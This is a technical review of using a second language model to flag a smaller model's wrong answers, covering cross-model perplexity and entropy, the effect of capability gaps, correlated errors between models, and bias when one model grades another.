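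Hamidieh and colleagues also varied the size of a single checking model while keeping Mistral 7B as the model under test. Even a checking model 0.43 times the size of Mistral 7B improved on self-consistency, and on TriviaQA larger and more capable checking models helped more. They also did the reverse, using four checking models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on models of increasing size, up to Qwen2.5-32B. Errors became harder to detect as the model under test grew, but the checking models still helped. Adding more checking models helped too, and the second typically made the biggest difference.

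The choice of models matters as well as their number. Hamidieh said in the MIT News article *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* that using models from different companies worked better than the more complex approaches the team had tried. Noisy copies of the model being tested gave smaller gains.

### When disagreement is informative

Disagreement works best as a warning when the question has one right answer. Hamidieh and colleagues measured two properties of each task to explain why. Redundancy is how much the models overlap in the questions they get right. Complementarity is how much accuracy would rise over the best single model if someone could always pick a model that was right.

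Suppose two models answer ten questions. One is right on questions 1 to 8, and the other is right on questions 3 to 10. Both are right on six of the ten questions that at least one gets right, so redundancy is 0.6. Each is 80% accurate, but choosing a model that is right on each question would give 100%, so complementarity is 0.2.

Across the tasks, the cross-model part detected errors better where redundancy was high (a correlation of +0.72) and worse where complementarity was high (−0.72). When models succeed on the same questions, they agree when right and tend to give different answers when wrong, so disagreement is a useful sign of error. Models that succeed on different questions could correct more of one another's mistakes, but their disagreement is a less reliable sign of error, because if only one of five is right, it disagrees with the other four. The correlations are imprecise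 because they come from about ten tasks.

Disagreement between models is most clearly misleading in summarisation. Two good summaries of an article can differ widely, and the models also succeeded on different articles. Qwen2.5-7B wrote acceptable summaries 48% of the time, compared with 12% to 20% for the other models. For its summaries, the cross-model part had an AUROC of 0.31, so the good ones usually differed more from the other models' summaries than the bad ones did. Adding the cross-model part still helped on this task on average across all five models, because it improved error detection for some of the weaker models.

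The same problem can arise when there is one right answer but the checking models are weaker. On maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B was the most accurate of the five models, at 69%. Adding the others' answers lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626.

### How common are confident errors?

The two findings are compatible, because even a very informative check can be a poor use of money if there are few errors to find. Hamidieh and colleagues show that disagreement is informative among confident answers, while Xue and colleagues ask where a limited number of calls does the most good.

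Suppose a check flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and each check costs 1 cent:

| Group of answers | Share wrong | Errors caught per 100 checks | False alarms per 100 checks | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, errors rare | 5% | 4 | 9.5 | 25 cents |
| Confident, errors common | 23% | 18.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 cents |
| Middle range | 40% | 32 | 6 | 3.1 cents |

If the budget covers only a few checks, they should go to answers in the middle range of confidence. Whether to check the confident answers as well depends on how often they are wrong and how much harm an error does. For medical advice, 25 cents is a low price for catching an error. But when errors are rare, most of the answers the larger model flags will be correct, and someone has to review those too.

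In practice, the error rate among confident answers varies greatly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) counts an answer to a financial question as confident if eight further samples all agree with it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, uses a looser standard of 80% agreement, on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Source | Confident answers | Share of those that were wrong |
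|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | *Confidently Wrong* | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | *Confidently Wrong* | 82% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Ding | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | Ding | 77% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Ding | 88% | 36% |

Qwen3-8B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B (70% against 60%), but a check that skipped confident answers would miss 63% of Qwen3-8B's errors, compared with about 13% of Llama's. On an easier set of financial questions, confident errors made up only 4% to 7% of all answers.

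Ding's figures need some caution. The GPT-4.1 data came from 53 participants in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. A smaller rerun with a known version again found high agreement and 48% accuracy. The Claude result covers only 48 questions. Some of the apparent confidence came from the order of the multiple-choice options. When Ding shuffled them, the content of GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same on only 56% of the questions. Shuffling the options takes little compute and can expose this kind of false confidence before calling another model.

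Bigger models don't necessarily make fewer confident errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted the cases in which a model's main answer and 15 further samples all gave the same wrong answer. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the number of these consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly as the models grew, while inconsistent errors became much rarer. Entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning detected inconsistent errors with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but consistent ones with AUROCs of only 0.36 to 0.54.

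Reasoning before answering also makes a model's errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their parameters. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. Fewer than half the answers were right on an average of 37% of problems with reasoning off and 14% with it on. A model that reasons therefore makes fewer errors, but a check based on self-consistency may miss a larger share of them.

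*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which leading models gave the same answer in all five samples on 89% to 97% of questions from the American law school admission test. The models made few errors, but they typically repeated each one all five times. A middle-range rule would miss nearly all of those errors, but finding them would mean checking many correct answers.

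Whether a small model seems confident also depends on how confidence is measured. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that small models' average entropy per token was below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model and dataset. At that average, a 100-token answer has less than 1 bit of entropy in total, so a trigger set at 2 bits for a single token would almost never fire. Disagreement among sampled answers was more useful for deciding when to call a larger model.

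### What each extra call costs

Xue and colleagues estimate the extra computation as the share of questions checked multiplied by the ratio of the models' sizes. A 70-billion-parameter model checking a 7-billion-parameter one adds ten times the computation of the self-consistency check if it checks every question, and four times if it checks 40% of them.

With models of similar size, Hamidieh and colleagues' method can add little computation, because it draws no more answers in total than a self-consistency check. On one graphics processor, the time for their TriviaQA test rose from 244 to 392 seconds, mostly because the extra models had to load. With five processors in parallel, it fell to about 78 seconds.

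The checking model also doesn't need to sample ten answers, because Gorbett and Jana's scores take only one forward pass over the small model's answer. By Xue and colleagues' rule of thumb, one pass of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as sampling ten answers from a 7-billion-parameter model. The self-consistency test used to decide whether to call the large model would then take as much compute as calling it every time.

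Tan, Sun and colleagues show that a single pass through the checking model can reveal confident errors. They trained a small classifier on the checking model's activations as it read the answer, and combined it with one trained on the activations of the model being checked. On fully consistent errors, the combination had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93, compared with 0.75 to 0.86 without the checking model. Unlike comparing sampled answers, this method requires access to both models' activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

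## Does the checking model have to be larger?

A checking model may help because it knows more than the small model, or just because it makes different mistakes. If extra knowledge matters most, checking should work better as the capability gap (the checker's lead in accuracy over the small model) grows. If different mistakes are enough, two equally able models from different developers should be able to check each other.

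The table shows how the two reasons combine, using calculated results for four possible checkers. In each case, a small model answers 60% of questions correctly, the checker answers the same questions, and every answer on which they differ is flagged. "Independent" means that the two models' mistakes are unrelated and that they never give the same wrong answer.

| Checker | Errors caught | Right answers flagged | AUROC |
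|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accurate, identical mistakes | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 60% accurate, independent mistakes | 100% | 40% | 0.80 |
| 90% accurate, makes only mistakes that the small model also makes | 75% | 0% | 0.88 |
| 90% accurate, independent mistakes | 100% | 10% | 0.95 |

For a yes-or-no flag, the AUROC is the average of the share of errors it catches and the share of right answers it leaves alone. The checker catches more errors when its mistakes differ from the small model's, and it leaves more right answers alone when it is more accurate. If the two models' mistakes are independent, the AUROC is (1 + a)/2, where a is the checker's accuracy. The formula doesn't include the small model's accuracy, so the AUROC doesn't depend on the accuracy gap between the two models.

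### Seven models checking one another

Gorbett and Jana tested their two scores, cross-model perplexity and cross-model entropy, on seven instruction-tuned models from five families. Gemma-270M, Qwen-0.5B and Llama-1B were very small, while Qwen-7B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Llama-3-8B were larger and similar in size. Some pairs had a small model and a much larger checker, and others had two of the similar-sized models. In every pair the checker was at least as accurate as the model it checked.

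The researchers used up to 2,000 questions in each of four settings. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The models answered TriviaQA's questions both with a supporting passage and from memory. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, which the models worked through step by step. These are the mean AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, over 14 or 15 pairs per setting:

| Test | Small model's own entropy | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
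|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA with passages | 0.732 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA from memory | 0.779 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

On MMLU, cross-model perplexity beat the small model's own entropy in 12 of 15 pairs. On TriviaQA, cross-model entropy barely beat the small model's own entropy when the small model had passages to read, and when it answered from memory, its own entropy beat both cross-model scores. On GSM8K, both cross-model scores were somewhat better than the small model's own entropy, but none of the three worked well.

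The advantage on MMLU comes largely from confident errors. When OLMo-7B was wrong and its checker, Llama-3-8B, was right, the average cross-model perplexity was 154 times as high as when both were right, and about 9 times its average across the other three cases (both right, both wrong, or only the checker wrong). OLMo-7B's own entropy hardly differed between the four cases. When Qwen-7B checked Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, cross-model perplexity was 18 times as high when only the checker was right as its average in the other cases, compared with 1.6 times for Llama-3-8B's own entropy. On GSM8K, the ratio for cross-model perplexity was only about 3.

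These multiples exaggerate the typical difference. A one-token answer with a probability of one in a million has a perplexity of a million, as much as a million fully expected answers combined. Ranking the answers avoids this problem. Gorbett and Jana ranked Qwen-0.5B's MMLU answers by their perplexity under Qwen-7B, and accuracy was 74 percentage points higher in the fifth with the lowest perplexity than in the fifth with the highest. Ranking by Qwen-0.5B's own entropy gave a difference of 23 points.

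### The effect of the capability gap

On MMLU, Gorbett and Jana found almost no correlation (0.12) between the capability gap and the AUROC of cross-model perplexity. The best result, an AUROC of 0.90, came from two models of the same size, with Qwen-7B checking OLMo-7B. On TriviaQA with passages, the correlation was 0.63, and pairs with large gaps had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with small gaps. GSM8K showed no clear trend (−0.22). Gorbett and Jana conclude that a checker with different training is enough for multiple-choice knowledge questions, while open-ended questions need a checker with knowledge the small model lacks.

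However, the MMLU correlation doesn't mean that any checker will do. It mixes pairs with different small models, whereas someone choosing a checker usually has one particular model to check. Grouping the MMLU results by small model gives a different picture:

| Model being checked | Checker with 42% to 56% accuracy | Llama-3-8B as checker (62%) | Qwen-7B as checker (72%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-270M | 0.56 and 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
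| Qwen-0.5B | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Llama-1B | not tested | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-7B | not tested | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3-8B | not tested | not applicable | 0.69 |

The weak checkers were only slightly better than chance, regardless of the accuracy gap between the two models. Llama-1B leads Gemma-270M by about 19 points of accuracy, and Llama-3-8B leads Llama-1B by about the same amount, yet the AUROC was 0.56 for the first pair and 0.82 for the second. This fits the calculation above, which depends on the checker's own accuracy rather than its lead over the small model.

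The reported correlation also covers only the 13 pairs with gaps above 5 points. The two excluded pairs, which were nearly equal, both scored 0.58, and including them raises the correlation to about 0.32. That is still weak evidence for an effect, since there are only 15 pairs and many of them share the same few models.

The checker can also come from the same developer as the model it checks. Qwen-7B checked Qwen-0.5B well, and Llama-3-8B checked Llama-1B better than Qwen-7B did, although Qwen-7B was 10 points more accurate on MMLU. On TriviaQA questions answered from memory, Llama-3-8B's check of Llama-1B had the highest AUROC of any pair, 0.94.

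A model with more parameters isn't always more accurate. On TriviaQA with passages, Llama-1B got 55% of the questions right and Llama-3-8B only 43%. Llama-3-8B got 67% from memory, without the passages, so its low score with them probably reflects trouble with the prompt or the eight-token limit on answers. The accuracy gaps between models with passages are therefore a doubtful measure of differences in knowledge. But the correlation between accuracy gap and AUROC is similar when the models answer from memory, about 0.61, so the evidence that a stronger checker helps on trivia doesn't come only from the tests with passages.

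### Why one pair did worse than chance

When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA with passages, the AUROC of cross-model perplexity was 0.42. Qwen-7B tended to assign lower perplexity to wrong answers than to right ones. The two models were almost equally accurate, at 65% and 64%, and Gorbett and Jana suggest they shared the same knowledge gaps. Mistral-7B's own entropy still detected errors well, with an AUROC of 0.85.

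Shared gaps can't easily explain a score this low. If the checker believed all of Mistral-7B's wrong answers, right and wrong answers would look equally unsurprising and the AUROC would be about 0.5. For it to be lower, something must have made the right answers look more surprising than the wrong ones. Mistral-7B's perplexity on its own answers had an even lower AUROC, 0.30, and that score doesn't involve a second model. The way the answers were worded or cut off may therefore be part of the cause.

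Similarly, Qwen-7B was 13 points more accurate than OLMo-7B in this setting, but its cross-model perplexity on OLMo-7B's answers had an AUROC of only 0.47. Checking whether the two models gave the same answer scored 0.85, so their disagreements were informative, but perplexity failed to capture them.

Cross-model entropy held up better, at 0.77 for Mistral-7B and 0.84 for OLMo-7B. It is less sensitive to wording, and it can work even when the two models have similar weaknesses, because a question that is hard for the checker is probably hard for the small model too. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) reports that models often succeed and fail on the same questions, which helps classifiers predict one model's errors from a different model's internal activations. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) likewise found that models with 3 to 72 billion parameters were not consistently better at predicting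 their own correctness than at predicting another model's.

### Letting the checking model answer

The most obvious alternative is to have the second model answer the question itself and see whether the answers match. Gorbett and Jana compared this with their own scores and two other checks, using only pairs with gaps above 5 points:

| Check | MMLU | TriviaQA with passages | TriviaQA from memory | GSM8K |
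|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Matching the second model's answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Entropy over ten of the small model's answers, grouped by meaning | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |
| Asking the second model whether the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |

Matching and perplexity perform about equally well on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter and generating it takes about as much compute as reading it. On GSM8K, matching performs far better but takes far more compute, because the checker has to write out a long solution.

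The difference on GSM8K probably arises because the small model's working influences a checker that reads it. Once the text contains "7 × 8 = 54", the later steps and the final answer may follow naturally from the mistake. A checker that starts from the question alone doesn't see that mistake. Scoring only the final number didn't fix the problem. On the eight pairs tested this way, the mean AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the full solution.

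Matching also makes the value of an accurate checker much clearer. On GSM8K, the AUROC averaged 0.96 with Qwen-7B as the checker, which solved 90% of the problems itself, and 0.86 with Llama-3-8B, which solved 61%. The formula (1 + a)/2 predicts 0.95 and 0.81. With Llama-1B, which solved only 37%, the AUROC averaged 0.84, although the formula predicts 0.69. Weak checkers can exceed the formula's prediction because the models tend to solve the same easy problems, so a weak checker disagrees with fewer right answers than it would if successes were independent.

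This version of matching compares answers as strings, so it treats two answers with the same meaning but different wording as a mismatch. Grouping answers by meaning would fix that, but questions with several right answers would still cause false alarms.

### Do the findings hold for stronger models?

Gorbett and Jana tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters and no pair in which the checker was clearly less accurate than the model it checked. Other studies cover both cases, though with different checks. Xue and colleagues found that weaker second models still added information, and Hamidieh and colleagues found the same for a checker less than half the size of the model under test.

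*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems. The checker read a solution, reasoned about it and declared it correct or incorrect. The researchers measured the benefit as the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus the accuracy of all solutions. For example, if 60 of 100 solutions are right and the checker accepts 55 of them along with 10 wrong ones, accuracy rises from 60% to about 85%, a gain of about 25 points.

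The gain from checking was largest when the checker came from a different family and smallest when a model checked its own answers. Among checkers from other families, the gain fell as the two models' solutions became more similar, because the checkers accepted more wrong solutions. But stronger models were also better at checking other families' work, so the checker's knowledge and its difference from the model being checked both contributed. Maths and logic puzzles benefited most. Factual questions benefited less because checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving one.

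Using a different model seems to matter more than using one from a different developer. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured the correlation between errors, where 0 means they are independent. It was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Most of the drop came from switching to another model, even one from the same family, which may be why larger models from the same family did so well in Gorbett and Jana's tests.

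*PROVE* (2026), which checks answers to questions about medical images, also found that it helps for the checker to be accurate and to differ from the model it checks. Each of the four models tested did worst when checking its own answers. The best checker was GPT-5.4, with an AUROC 0.086 above the next best.

The difficulty of the questions limits how much a better checker can help. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 models' ability to solve problems with their ability to judge solutions. The two were closely related on problems of medium difficulty, but on hard problems a more capable checker was little better. Stronger models' errors were also harder to spot. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, whose mistakes tend to occur within coherent reasoning.

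A smaller checker can still be useful if it knows enough about the subject. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend its answers while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, the answers that Haiku accepted without revision were right 84% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of much harder expert questions, the accepted answers were right less often than the rest, at 15% compared with about 22%. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate.

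On the same exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a useful check on GPT-5.5. The answers it accepted were right 59% of the time, and the others 31%. The model being checked also changed, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the better checker.

In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) used the same small model throughout and varied only the checker. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to write answers to which the checker assigns higher probability, then had other models compare its answers with those of the untrained version. The trained version won 70% of these comparisons when it was trained with the largest checker, which has about 4 billion parameters, and 56% when it was trained with a checker whose weights were random. More capable checkers generally gave better results. This is indirect evidence, since training can improve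 style as well as correctness.

### Finding errors and finding their cause

To detect errors, the checker needs to be reasonably accurate on the questions at hand, and its mistakes need to differ somewhat from those of the model it checks. A larger model often meets both conditions, but a different model of the same size can too.

Telling missing knowledge apart from an open question requires more of the second model. If it is just as unsure as the small model but favours different answers, there is good reason to distrust the small model's answer, but the labelling method of Ahdritz and colleagues would still classify the question as open. The second model's distribution isn't a good stand-in for the true one just because its knowledge has different gaps.

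The AUROCs above measure only whether a score picks out wrong answers, mostly on questions with one accepted answer, so they don't test this use.

Average log loss on real text is a better basis for choosing a reference model than parameter count. A model's average log loss estimates its total uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the same for every model that reads the same text, so the difference between two models' losses is the difference in their epistemic uncertainty. If the small model's loss is 2.6 bits per token and a candidate's is 2.3, the candidate has 0.3 bits less epistemic uncertainty per token on average.

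The text has to be new to both models, and the comparison should be per character if they split text into tokens differently. The comparison gives only an average, so the candidate may still be further from the truth than the small model on a particular question. It doesn't take size into account, so a model no bigger than the small one, but trained on more text about the subject, could be a better reference than a much larger general model.

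## What if both models make the same mistakes?

When the small and large models give the same wrong answer, every comparison described so far can make that answer look right. Both entropies may be near zero, both models may give the answer's tokens high probabilities, and the sampled answers may match. Comparing the two models' outputs further is unlikely to expose the error.

Agreement between the two models is still evidence that an answer is correct. Most questions have many possible wrong answers, so two models whose errors are unrelated seldom give the same one. The more their errors depend on each other, the weaker this evidence is.

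### How many agreed answers are wrong?

Suppose the small model gets 40% of a set of four-option multiple-choice questions wrong and the large model gets 20% wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.2 = 8% of the questions. In a third of those cases they pick the same wrong option, so they share an error on 2.7% of the questions. Both are right on 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. They therefore agree on 50.7% of the questions, and about 5% of the agreed answers are wrong.

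Now suppose the models are no less accurate than before, but both are wrong on 16% of the questions and pick the same wrong option on 60% of those. They give the same wrong answer on 9.6% of all the questions and are both right on 56%, so about 15% of the answers they agree on are wrong.

In general, let s and l be the error rates of the small and large models, b the share of questions that both get wrong, and m how often their wrong answers match on those questions. Then

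share of agreed answers that are wrong = mb / (mb + 1 − s − l + b).

In the example, b and m contribute about equally to the increase:

| | Wrong answers match a third of the time | Wrong answers match 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong on 8% of questions | 5% | 9% |
| Both wrong on 16% of questions | 9% | 15% |

Overlapping errors also make disagreement a stronger sign that the small model is wrong. It is wrong in 76% of disagreements if the errors are independent, and in 88% in the overlapping case. But checking for disagreement misses 24% of the small model's errors in the overlapping case, compared with 7% if the errors are independent.

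In the extreme case, the large model is wrong only when the small model gives the same wrong answer. The large model is then right whenever the two disagree, but a quarter of the answers they agree on are wrong, which is worse than the large model's overall error rate of 20%.

### How often do models share errors?

The 60% in the example matches a measured average. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published answers of hundreds of models on two leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and one, HELM, by Stanford. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched:

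| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Matches expected by chance | Matches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Two models are less likely to agree by chance on the Hugging Face leaderboard because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models there agreed more often than expected by chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM.

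When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate, even if they came from different companies. According to the researchers' regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. That rises to about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy. It is about 58% if one is a standard deviation above average and the other is a standard deviation below, as a large and a small model might be.

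The chance figures assume that when a model errs, it is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options, which is rarely true. If one wrong option is chosen 80% of the time and the other two 10% each, two models that both err and choose independently will match 66% of the time. So the 60% agreement on HELM could partly reflect some wrong options being more likely to be chosen than others. That wouldn't make an agreed answer any safer, but switching to a model with different training may not help if it chooses the same wrong option.

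Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the trend. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same error, and these questions make up a larger share of an accurate model's errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that allows for accuracy. Their score, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

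CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that answers sampled from the two models match, averaged over the questions. A CAPA score of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. In the example with dependent errors, observed agreement is 0.656 and expected agreement is 0.507, so CAPA is about 0.30.

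Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. CAPA scores were higher in the more accurate groups. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so question difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend.

The pattern also appears in newer models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The meaning of that number depends on how it was averaged. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, any question that only one model missed counts as 100%.

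Two models can confidently make the same mistake. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA Diamond science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with the 27% to 38% expected from their preferences for certain answer letters alone. On these shared errors, repeated samples from each model mostly gave the same answer, so a self-consistency check would have missed them too. However, each comparison used only 12 to 15 questions, and the difference for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

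### Are small and large models more independent?

The problem of shared mistakes depends on how often both models err on the same question (b in the formula), as well as how often their wrong answers match. A small and a large model may err together less often than two strong ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim measured shared mistakes among models that judge which of two responses is better (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026). With only two options, two judges that are both wrong always give the same wrong answer. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on 400 comparisons, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. At that rate, if two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, about 5% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong, compared with less than 1% if their errors were independent.

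The correlation between errors averaged 0.42 for frontier judges from different companies, but only 0.07 when one judge was a frontier model and the other a small open one. The frontier judges were wrong 11% of the time on average and the small ones 34%. At those rates, a frontier judge and a small one that agree would both be wrong about 6% of the time if their errors were independent, and a correlation of 0.07 raises that to only about 7%.

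This is encouraging for a method that pairs a small model with a large one, but judging responses is a different task from recalling facts. It doesn't contradict the HELM figures, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had got wrong.

### What happens when a model grades another model?

Kim and colleagues also tested how shared errors affect scores when one model's answers serve as the answer key for others. They used each company's most accurate model on HELM as a judge, marked every other model's answers against the judge's, and compared these scores with the true ones. Judges gave weaker models scores that were too high, especially models from the same company. Judges gave stronger models scores that were too low, because any right answer that differed from the judge's counted as wrong.

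Inflated scores for weaker models are a sign that the judge shares their errors. In the worked example, the small model is right on 60% of the questions. With dependent errors, it agrees with the large model on 65.6%, so its judged accuracy is 5.6 percentage points too high. If the errors were independent, the models would agree on only 50.7%, and the judged accuracy would be too low.

If the small model were the judge instead, the same 65.6% agreement would become the large model's score, well below its true accuracy of 80%.

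Models that judge written answers have a similar problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models that were more similar to them as measured by CAPA, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged.

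### Why do models share errors?

The most obvious reason two models make the same mistakes is that they share training data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, list the training data that developers have disclosed. GPT, Llama and PaLM models all learned from Common Crawl (a large scrape of the web), Wikipedia and collections of books. If a popular page gives the wrong birth year for a composer, every model that learned from it may repeat the error. Developers have disclosed much less since 2023, so users often can't check how much two models' training data overlaps.

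Gaps in training data can also lead different models to invent the same thing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) found that, in code that models wrote in the programming language Rust, 55% of the non-existent modules appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% of the other inventions. The models weren't choosing from a list of options, so they are unlikely to have matched by chance. The paper suggests that incomplete training data leads different models to make similar mistakes about modules, while the other inventions depend more on context.

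Models that share an architecture, the design of the network, also tend to make more similar errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture was associated with a 7.6-percentage-point increase in the rate of matching wrong answers. Some of these models may also have started from the same trained parameters, so the architecture may not explain the whole increase. Goel and colleagues did a preliminary analysis of models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture that most language models use, and concluded that switching architectures might not make errors much more diverse.

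A model trained on another model's outputs picks up its mistakes directly. This is a particular risk when a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers and then uses the large model to check the small one. It can also happen by accident, because the web now contains a lot of text from many models. In Vu and colleagues' experiments, models trained on one another's outputs sometimes learned concepts missing from their own data, but they could also become more alike on tasks they shared.

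The effect of post-training is less clear. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger in instruction-tuned models. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small judges with reinforcement learning, the average correlation between errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The training lasted only 100 steps, so this is weak evidence about the effect of a full post-training run.

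Sometimes both models fail because of the question or its format. Several of the hardest questions on Colombian law depended on a document missing from the prompt or a ruling issued after the models' training, and one answer option contradicted itself by giving a figure as "thirty percent (10%)". Models may also tend to pick the same answer letters. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, as they would if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended mostly on one model, Llama-3.2-1B. Rotating the options is an easy way to rule out this preference before attributing shared mistakes to a gap in knowledge.

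A high correlation between models' errors doesn't always mean they share a flaw. For example, two perfect forecasters would both give a 10% chance to an event that has a 10% chance, and both would miss by 90 percentage points whenever it happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research. Some of the correlation between the models comes from events that nobody could have predicted.

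### How can an open question look settled?

Models can also give similar answers when there is no single right one. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended prompts such as "Write a metaphor about time". Most of the metaphors compared time to a river. When asked to describe iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some identical phrases.

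Jiang and colleagues also used an embedding model to compare different models' responses to the same prompt, and the similarity averaged 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that this is weaker evidence than it appears. Responses to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so even those that express different ideas typically scored about 0.7.

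Their count of the metaphors is more convincing. Of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river, as did 90.2% of 2,150 responses from the original study's data. People might favour the river too, in which case the models would be reproducing a real preference, but neither study reports a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests and found that the models' responses were much more alike than people's.

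Suppose both models give "river" a probability of 0.98 as a metaphor for time, and give two other images 0.01 each. Both entropies are 0.16 bits, as low as we would expect for a question with one right answer, such as which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack. If the small model's answers are more varied, with an entropy of 2 bits, Ahdritz and colleagues' labelling method counts that variety as missing knowledge. A check based on disagreement would also flag a metaphor as a likely error if the small model wrote that time is a thief.

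Post-training can narrow a single model's answers in a similar way. Convergence between models is harder to notice because another company's model seems to provide independent confirmation, even though a third model would probably produce "river" too.

Rewording the prompt reduces the convergence but doesn't eliminate it. On twelve topics, Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other phrasings, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective phrasings, the most common idea's share of classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

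### What helps against shared errors?

Choosing models from different families reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. In the Hugging Face regression, two models from different companies and with different architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both missed, compared with 54% for models that shared both and 13% expected by chance. *HalluScore* (2026) found that related models often hallucinate on the same questions, with an overlap of 66% between two DeepSeek models and 67% between two Grok models.

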